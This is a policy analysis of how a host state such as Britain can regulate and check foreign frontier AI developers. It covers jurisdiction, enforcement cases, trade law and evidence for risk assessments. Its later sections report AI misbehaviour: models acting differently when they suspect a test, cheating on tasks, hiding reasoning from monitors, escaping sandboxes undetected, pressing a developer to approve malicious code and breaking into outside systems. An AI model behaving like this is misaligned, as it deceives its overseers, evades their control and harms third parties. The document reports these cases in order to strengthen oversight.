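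The law should also specify where a remedy applies. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice decided that Google had to remove certain search results only within the EU, because the legislation did not require wider removal, though legislators could have required it. A similar limit could defeat the purpose of an order against an AI developer. If the developer repaired a model's safeguards only for British users, a criminal in another country could still use the unrepaired version to attack a British hospital.

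### Three ways to decide which models the law covers

Suppose an American developer has a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. A British law could apply if someone places the model on the British market, if people in Britain use its output, or if it could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK, the wording suggested by Caputo and colleagues. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market, and AI systems that are placed on that market or whose output is used in the EU.

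| Test | The developer sells the model in Britain | A reseller supplies it to Britain | Nobody offers it in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | Covers the developer | Covers the developer if it allowed the reseller to supply Britain; otherwise the duty may fall on the reseller | Does not apply |
| Use of output | Covers the developer | Covers the developer, unless the law requires it to have intended use in Britain | Applies only if someone abroad uses the model and sends the results to Britain |
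| Harmful effects | Covers the developer if serious harm in Britain is foreseeable | The same | The same |

The market test is the easiest to apply because a regulator can prove a sale with an invoice, but resellers complicate it. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that general-purpose AI passes through many companies, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where others may distribute its model, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway takes on the developer's duties. This is fair to the developer, but it may make a small software firm responsible for a training run it knows nothing about.

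An output test can cover people who have never dealt with Britain. If an architect in Texas drafts a plan with the model and emails it to a client in Leeds, someone in Britain is using the output. The preamble to the AI Act reduces this problem by referring to output *intended* for use in the EU.

Only the effects test clearly covers a model that the developer keeps for itself. But a model with strong hacking abilities could harm almost any country, so almost every country could claim the right to regulate it. Caputo and colleagues propose the effects clause only as a backstop for emergencies, which seems the best use for it. Detailed duties on testing and documentation could apply to models on the market, and the regulator could use the clause when it had evidence that any other model posed a serious danger.

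The effects clause is the broadest test and also the hardest to enforce. It may give Britain the right to make rules for a developer that sells nothing there, but no means of enforcing them. A developer that does sell in Britain has revenue there that a court can reach.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied tens of billions of pictures of faces from the internet. Its clients, mainly police and security agencies, upload a photograph and receive matching images with links to where they appeared. In May 2022, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. The company had no corporate presence in Britain, and its British clients had made only 721 searches, in a trial that ended in March 2020.

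UK data protection law covers a foreign company if its processing of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office lacked jurisdiction over one foreign company, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, and that a company can fall under the law when its clients do the monitoring. The judges distinguished the KBR case because this law expressly applies to companies abroad.

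Clearview also argued that regulating it would interfere with the foreign governments it serves. The Upper Tribunal found no authority for giving immunity to an independent private company just because it sells services to a state. An American AI developer with military customers might try the same argument.

The case is not over. Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, 2025, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*), and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no judgment. If the ICO wins, a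 lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified, more than four years after the ICO imposed it.

Other European authorities have imposed larger fines. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was obeying the French order. The Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public record of Clearview paying any of it.

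An American lawsuit had a clearer effect on Clearview's business. In May 2022, the company settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union in Illinois and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The Illinois court could enforce that promise against a company whose assets and main customers were in America.

### Ofcom and 4chan

The UK's Online Safety Act requires websites to assess the risk of illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. It covers foreign sites that target British users or have a significant number of them. It also covers sites that people in Britain can use and that pose a material risk of significant harm to them. Parliament has already adopted a kind of effects test, though only for services available in Britain.

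4chan is an American message board that says it has no operations or infrastructure outside the United States. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, concluded that the Online Safety Act applied to it because the site advertised more than 20 million visitors a month and said that over 7% of its users were in the UK (Ofcom, *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*, 2025). 4chan and another American forum sued in response (404 Media, *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over its Age Verification Law*), and a court dismissed the suit (Curcio, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, 2026).

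| Date | Event | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2025 | Ofcom demands 4chan's risk assessment and gets no answer | None yet |
| 27 August 2025 | The two forums sue Ofcom in Washington, D.C. | |
| 13 October 2025 | Ofcom fines 4chan for ignoring two requests for information | £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days |
| 19 March 2026 | Ofcom fines 4chan for having no age checks (£450,000), no adequate risk assessment (£50,000) and inadequate terms of service (£20,000) | £520,000, plus up to £800 a day from 3 April to 1 June |
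| 15 September 2026 | A federal judge dismisses the forums' lawsuit | |

If 4chan never complied, the daily penalties would bring the total to £594,000. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

The American judge, Rudolph Contreras, ruled that Ofcom had the immunity from lawsuits that US law gives to foreign governments. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes his explanation that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword" rather than to defend themselves. He added, without ruling on the point, that they could defend themselves if Ofcom tried to collect its fines in the United States. Ofcom can therefore keep fining 4chan, though 4chan can probably still avoid paying.

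4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne (2026), argues in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* that the dispute is over for practical purposes. He is not neutral, but Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, conceded part of his argument to MPs on 20 October 2026. She said that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might have to accept that it "won't be able to recover that money". Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes an account of her evidence which states that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors, and three were still running unchanged.

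Some companies do change their behaviour, however. Ofcom (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had fined a pornography provider £730,000 and that the provider had introduced age checks. Another provider, Kick, received a lower fine after introducing age checks than a company that had not complied (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Byrne himself writes that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused. The others may not all have complied, but 4chan's open defiance is clearly unusual.

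Frontier developers have more in common with large social media companies, which have offices and revenue in Britain and fight regulators in British courts. TikTok lost an appeal in August 2026 against a £12.7 million fine for unlawfully processing the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies challenged Ofcom's requests for information as too burdensome and lost. Litigation can delay a regulator for years, but a company that does business in Britain has a strong reason to obey the final judgment.

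### Why foreign courts will not collect a fine

Courts in both Britain and the United States generally refuse to collect fines for a foreign government. US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another. The US Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that whether this rule applies depends on whether the foreign judgment compensates an injured person or punishes a wrong against the public. If an American model caused a blackout in Leeds, a California court would be much more likely to enforce a British judgment awarding damages to the electricity network than a fine imposed by a British regulator.

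Governments have good reasons to want the rule that courts don't collect foreign fines. An American court that collected British fines would be using American power to carry out British policy. It would also have to decide which other governments to help. For example, Russian courts have imposed penalties on Google larger than the world economy, and few people outside Russia would want a court in California to collect them.

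American courts can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with the US Constitution. This gave 4chan a second defence because its case concerned speech. An AI developer might claim that a British order restricts its model's output, but that argument would be weaker against a duty to test for weapons risks or protect a model from theft. The developer might not need the argument, since the rule against collecting foreign penalties applies whatever the subject.

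Treaties currently do little to help regulators enforce penalties abroad. The law firm Katten's briefing *A Byrne Storm Is Brewing* notes that the 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, which could prevent Ofcom from using it. Governments can agree to enforce penalties from countries they trust, as EU members already do with many of each other's financial penalties. A similar agreement on AI would need the consent of the developer's home country.

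The US Congress may instead make enforcement riskier for foreign regulators. Byrne argues that two bills, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would let Americans sue foreign "censors" who target them, by removing the immunity that protected Ofcom. Neither bill was law when he wrote in October 2026. Congress, and then the courts, would decide whether an order about AI testing counted as censorship.

### What a regulator can reach at home

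A country can collect a fine more easily from assets within its borders. Katten explains that if a company does not pay Ofcom, Ofcom can go to an English court, and the court's judgment could lead to the seizure of assets in the UK. Suppose Britain fines an American developer £100 million, the developer's British subsidiary has £15 million in the bank, and British customers owe the developer £40 million for the current quarter.

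The court could order the customers to pay the £40 million to the state instead of to the developer. The subsidiary's £15 million is harder to take because it belongs to a legally separate company. Parliament can deal with this in advance by making companies in the same group jointly liable, as the Online Safety Act allows in some cases. Even then, Britain would collect only £55 million and have to wait for future sales to recover the rest.

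A local representative does not increase this sum if it is not liable for the developer's breaches, as under the EU AI Act. A host state could get more security by requiring a deposit or insurance before a foreign developer enters the market, as customs authorities often do with importers. The money would then be available before any dispute began.

A country can also act through a foreign developer's business partners. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it, though a block may not stop determined users. Similarly, Britain could order a cloud company with a data centre there to stop offering a particular AI model. Ansari cautions that checks designed for a few customers renting huge clusters are harder to apply to streams of small automated requests, but removing one named model from sale is much simpler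 than checking what everyone does with it. None of these measures would stop people from running open-weight copies on their own computers.

A country may also be able to act against individual managers. Katten warns that overseas managers who face criminal charges under the Online Safety Act could risk arrest when they travel to the UK. The threat of arrest might be justified if a manager had deliberately concealed a dangerous model, but it would be a drastic response to a late test report. It could also discourage a developer from employing anyone in Britain.

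### Trade law and the way a model is made

Trade law is another limit, because a foreign government could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that a safety rule unfairly restricts its companies' exports. Developers cannot bring such cases themselves.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to mandatory rules on goods, including rules on "related processes and production methods". Governments have long argued about rules on processes that leave no trace in the product. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles, a requirement that made no difference to the shrimp themselves. It objected mainly to how rigidly and unevenly the US applied the ban, and in 2001 it accepted a revised version that let other countries protect turtles by comparably effective methods.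 However, it decided the case under the WTO's general agreement on goods, not the Technical Barriers agreement, and the general agreement has its own exceptions for conservation and health.

Many development-stage duties are more closely connected to the product, because training data and testing affect what the finished model does, much as hygiene in a factory affects a medicine. A rule on how a developer uses unreleased models inside the company is more like the rule on turtles, because it may not affect the product that the host state imports.

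But most people use frontier models over the internet, so a WTO panel might treat them as services. The General Agreement on Trade in Services requires a country to treat services from all WTO members alike. It requires the country to treat foreign services as well as domestic ones only in sectors where the country has promised to do so. In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on Antigua's complaint about American restrictions on online gambling. It accepted that the US could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that the US had not shown that it applied the restrictions equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races.

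To withstand a challenge under either agreement, a government would be wise to show that its AI rule:

- applies to domestic and foreign developers on the same terms
- addresses a real risk to life, health or security, supported by evidence
- restricts trade no more than necessary, because an easier measure such as testing the finished model would not protect people as well
- accepts foreign checks that provide equivalent protection
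- follows relevant international standards where they are suitable, and gives other countries a chance to comment on a draft

A computing threshold that happens to cover only American and Chinese companies could meet these conditions if it reflects the danger. It would look much more suspicious if the government had set it just above the computing used to train the largest domestic model.

Some newer trade agreements also prohibit governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of sale. The UK-Japan agreement does so but exempts regulators' investigations. A law that requires access to models should therefore tie each request to a specific inspection and protect trade secrets. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code.

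A government that loses a WTO case may not have to change much. After the gambling ruling, the US kept its restrictions, and Antigua won the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a government can now often leave a case unresolved by appealing. A powerful home state that objects to an AI safety rule may find it quicker to threaten tariffs than to bring a WTO case.

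## Whether a regulator can check a risk assessment made abroad

A court can take a developer's British revenue only after the regulator shows that the developer broke a rule. For a safety rule, that often means showing that a risk assessment was wrong or incomplete. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants independent checks on developers' safety claims, but most of the evidence is on a foreign company's computers or in its employees' heads.

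A risk assessment might state that a model's filters stop nearly all requests for help with a pathogen, and that staff tested them for six weeks before the chief executive approved the release. A regulator in London can try the filters itself, but it can't learn from the model whether staff tested them for six weeks or whether the chief executive saw the worst results.

The table lists the kinds of evidence a regulator might use, roughly from weakest to strongest.

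| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm | Does anyone need to be in the home state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the developer claims, and whether its reasoning is consistent | That the results are true or complete | No |
| Compelled documents | Which tests staff recorded, with what results, and who approved the release | Dangers that nobody looked for or wrote down | No, if the developer fears the penalty for refusing |
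| Tests through the public interface | What the released model does when asked | Abilities hidden behind safeguards; how the company trained the model | No |
| Deeper access to the model | What the model can do without safeguards, and some of its reasoning | How the company secured the model or used it internally | Usually not, if the developer allows remote access |
| Auditors inside the company | Whether staff follow the procedures that the company describes | That the procedures are good enough | Yes |
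| Incident records and whistleblowers | Failures that really happened, and evidence the developer left out | That there were no other failures | Not to read records, but often to protect the whistleblower |

### Published reports and compelled documents

Some published reports are detailed enough for a regulator to challenge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out numbered claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. A regulator in any country can look for flaws in this argument and hold the company to it later. But Anthropic decides what to redact, and a reader can't tell whether the company left out an experiment that went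 badly.

A regulator can learn more from reports by comparing them over time. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A regulator could reasonably ask why the earlier tests had not already done so.

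Other developers publish much less about risk. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when it encounters ambiguity. The warning helps a business decide how to instruct the model, but a regulator can't use it to judge what the developer did about the problem.

Documents that a regulator compels a developer to hand over are better evidence than those it volunteers, because the regulator chooses the questions and can punish a false answer. Test logs can show whether staff tested the version that the company released or an earlier one. Meeting minutes can show who objected. The developer can send all of this from California, so the regulator needs only a penalty that the developer takes seriously. However, officials have to know what to ask for, and they may get 10,000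 pages in which the important result is hard to find.

### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU has the most developed legal powers of this kind. Article 91 covers documents and information, and Article 92 covers evaluations of the model itself. A case could go through these steps:

1. The AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the developer. It can also skip this and send a formal request.
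2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires, plus any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request.
3. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible for what they write.
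4. If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The office can also evaluate a model in order to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. In that case it does not first have to find the documents insufficient.
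5. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.
6. It can demand access through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must again give reasons and a deadline.

These powers suit a regulator with no staff in California, because the developer has to deliver the evidence to Brussels.

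Neither article lets officials enter the developer's offices or question an engineer in private. Even EU competition officials, who can search business premises inside the EU, cannot search offices in San Francisco. The wording on access mentions source code but not model weights, and it does not state whether the developer must switch off its safeguards for the test. The phrase "appropriate technical means" is broad enough to support demands for the weights and for testing without safeguards, though a developer could contest them in court.

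### Model reports and outside evaluators under the Code

The Code of Practice gives the AI Office more information before it uses these powers. A signatory's model report must describe the model, how the company developed it, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. It must also explain why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim report.

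For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can check whether answers it graded as harmless really were. But if the company had wrongly graded 10% of the answers, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five samples included none of the errors. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so routinely for the most serious risks.

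The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a model that has already been through the process.
- The company searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and could not find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

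The model report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why the company used no outside evaluator. After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with few safeguards.

The first exception could let a developer make a series of small changes without outside testing, even as each new model differs more from the last one outsiders examined. The second is worrying because few people can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and the developer can hire many of them. Even when outsiders do test a model, the company chooses them, so the AI Office still has a reason to run its own tests.

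### Testing a Chinese model: Kimi K3

A regulator can test a released model without having legal powers over the developer or visiting its country. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. They published their results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to make the weights available.

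*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

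| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the two best |

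Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than frontier models but better than other open-weight models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. If Moonshot had claimed that the model refuses to help hackers, this check would have shown the claim to be false within a week of release.

The institutes note that they could run only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so ordinary users would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. The simulated network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

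Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. But that one success shows that the model can complete the attack. Ten failures would not have ruled this out.

The assessment covers only hacking. It does not cover whether Moonshot had tested the model for help with biological weapons, what it had removed from the training data, how it protected the weights or how long its staff had used the model before release. UK AISI said it planned to put Kimi K3 through the tests it uses for other open-weight models once the weights were public. With the weights, testers can remove safeguards and study the model's internal workings without Moonshot's help, but they still can't read the minutes of its meetings.

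### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

Suppose a developer claims that its filters fail on fewer than one dangerous request in a thousand. A regulator sends 3,000 such requests and gets no harmful answers. Does this confirm the claim?

If the filters fail at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result. This is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

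The result only just supports the claim. A single harmful answer in the 3,000 trials would have raised the upper limit to about 0.16%. The regulator would need three million trials without a harmful answer to support a claim of one failure in a million. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for a popular model, because a million dangerous requests could produce a thousand harmful answers.

This calculation works only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. If the regulator sends 3,000 rewordings of the same question, it learns little about how the filter handles other questions. Random trials also don't represent criminals, who keep trying requests until one works, then reuse it and perhaps share it. A filter could pass 3,000 ordinary trials and still fail almost every time against one well-designed prompt, so regulators need both a large random sample and skilled people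 to attack the filter.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. But a regulator that saw only the 7% result would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on that task by a factor of nearly five.

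### Deeper access and models that suspect a test

With the developer's help, testers can switch off safeguards, read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and measure activity inside the model. For example, UK AISI needed to see that reasoning, not just the final answers, to find that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier model to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning.

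Testers can do much of this checking from London if the company agrees. But Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2.

In December 2026, AISI reported a result from that testing about *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure comes from one pre-release test, according to a summary of the study by the Chinese news site ifeng.com. It does not show that the model was sure it was being tested or behaved better because of it.

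The 96% figure is part of a wider study. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track how easily a monitor could catch an AI agent misbehaving. As UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, the monitor is typically another AI model, which reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The ifeng.com summary describes three experiments:

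- The researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could therefore miss much more of it.
- They told models to leave specific content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
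- They had models try to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what an agent can do. The monitor saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

The last figure comes from tests of a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards, and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to attempt an escape. If it made one attempt in each remaining run, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

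If the 96% figure applied to the 3,000 clean trials, the model would have considered that it might be in a test in all but 120 of them. On the pessimistic assumption that only those 120 trials are informative about real use, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 3/120, or 2.5%. The truth is probably somewhere between those figures, but the regulator doesn't know where.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether this awareness affects what Mythos 5.2 does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and found that, in 43% of transcripts, it treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so outsiders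 can't tell how much to discount its good results.

Even testers who see the same model can disagree about why it behaves as it does. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In an AISI test, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. But the two organisations disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

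Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. A developer should therefore not be able to dismiss a failed test by arguing that the model recognised it was being tested.

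### Auditors inside the company

An auditor in the developer's offices can check claims that testing the model could not settle. The auditor can compare the version that staff tested with the version on sale, ask an engineer why an evaluation ended early, and see who can copy the weights. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will use outside auditors, who could do this work if the companies give them enough access.

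So far, outside reviewers have often seen much less. Working for METR, an independent evaluator, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. A review like this can find a weak argument but can't verify the facts behind it. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

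A company's veto over publication would matter less to a host state if the auditor had to send the full report to that state's regulator. The company could then keep its secrets out of the public version without deciding what the regulator learns.

An assessor's independence also depends on who pays it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, which gave it a strong reason not to upset its client. Enron collapsed the next year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models.

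A developer that can choose its certifier has an incentive to prefer a lenient one, even with Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom. A further problem for a host state is that the developer's home government would probably have authorised the certifier. Competition might produce better and cheaper methods, but it would be safer for a regulator to assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer.

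Competence may be even harder to guarantee. An audit team needs people who understand machine learning, computer security and weapons, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or might like to. Auditing is also getting harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, Taylor and colleagues found that some properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected.

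Ball points out that developers now update their models almost weekly, so an audit of one model could be out of date before the auditor has finished writing it up. This is another reason to inspect the company as a whole.

Developers will want to keep their methods from competitors, and the public has an interest in keeping weapons information secret. For both reasons, auditors can work on the company's own computers and take away only their conclusions. The developer's home state may still object. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the US export directive of June 2026 applied even to foreign nationals in the United States. A British auditor might therefore have needed a licence to do the audit in San Francisco.

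Accounting offers an encouraging example of a regulator getting access abroad. American inspectors must be able to check the auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, but China kept them out for more than a decade. In 2020, Congress passed a law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. In 2022, China let the inspectors work in Hong Kong, where they found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined, which had been the main outside check on the companies' accounts.

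### Incident records and whistleblowers

An incident can disprove a claim that every test had supported. OpenAI believed that its testing environment was isolated until its agents escaped in July 2026. Records of such incidents are strong evidence because the regulator does not have to guess whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. But the records may be incomplete, because a search for incidents can miss some.

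A developer can easily miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which a model might have had internet access. The search found three cases in which models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January.

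Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed those. That review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A foreign regulator could not have repeated the search without extensive access and computing power. But it could have asked for the search method, a random sample of the transcripts that the first scan did not flag, and a second review by a different company's model. In this case, preparing to show records to an outsider was enough to reveal the missing incident.

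Whistleblowers can reveal evidence that the developer did not intend to share. An engineer may know that a manager cancelled a test after bad early results, or that the version in the risk assessment is not the one on sale. Although a single employee can be mistaken or have a grievance, she can name the cancelled test, and a regulator with a power like Article 91 can then demand the results.

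## Who decides what risk is acceptable

Suppose a British regulator has checked an American developer's risk assessment and agrees that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a disaster that kills thousands of people. The model will also help millions of people in their work. The developer wants to release it and the regulator doesn't. More testing won't settle the dispute, because they agree about the size of the risk but disagree about whether it is worth taking.

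The size of a risk is a factual question, even when the answer is uncertain. Whether to accept it depends on what the benefits are worth, who gets them and who would suffer if things went wrong. The risk assessment itself includes some of these value judgements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows European and Californian law, counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that contributed to a hundred separate accidents killing 40 people each would stay below the death threshold, despite 4,000 deaths in total. The threshold resembles the one in California's SB 53, so legislators had already made part of this value judgement.

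### Developer, reviewed developer or state

A government can let the developer decide what risk is acceptable, under a safety framework the company writes itself. The best argument for this is that the developer knows the model best and can act fastest. It sees a worrying test result the same day and can stop a training run without a hearing, while a regulator has to give reasons it can defend in court. A company can also hold itself to a stricter standard than any legislature has agreed on.

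Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers still decide how much risk to accept, but they have to write down their criteria in advance and let the regulator see them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that fixed criteria stop companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The regulator also doesn't have to invent tests for a technology it doesn't build. It can compare companies' criteria and ask the most lenient company to explain its choice.

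The case for letting the state decide is that a developer can gain from a risk that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn the developer £1 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing society £10 trillion. The expected cost to society is £10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth £500 billion, its own expected loss is only £500 million, so it would go ahead if it considered only its own money. Voters can also remove a government that takes too many risks with their lives, which they can't do to a company in California. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much.

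### The EU's procedure

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers this decision. A developer that has signed it must take these steps:

1. It defines *risk tiers* for each of the four risks that every signatory has to consider. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave.
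2. It explains in its framework how it will use the tiers, and why this will keep each risk, and the model's overall risk, acceptable. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of settling it.
3. It compares the model with the tiers, allowing for a safety margin.
4. If it finds the risks acceptable, it can proceed, and it gives the AI Office a detailed justification in the model report.
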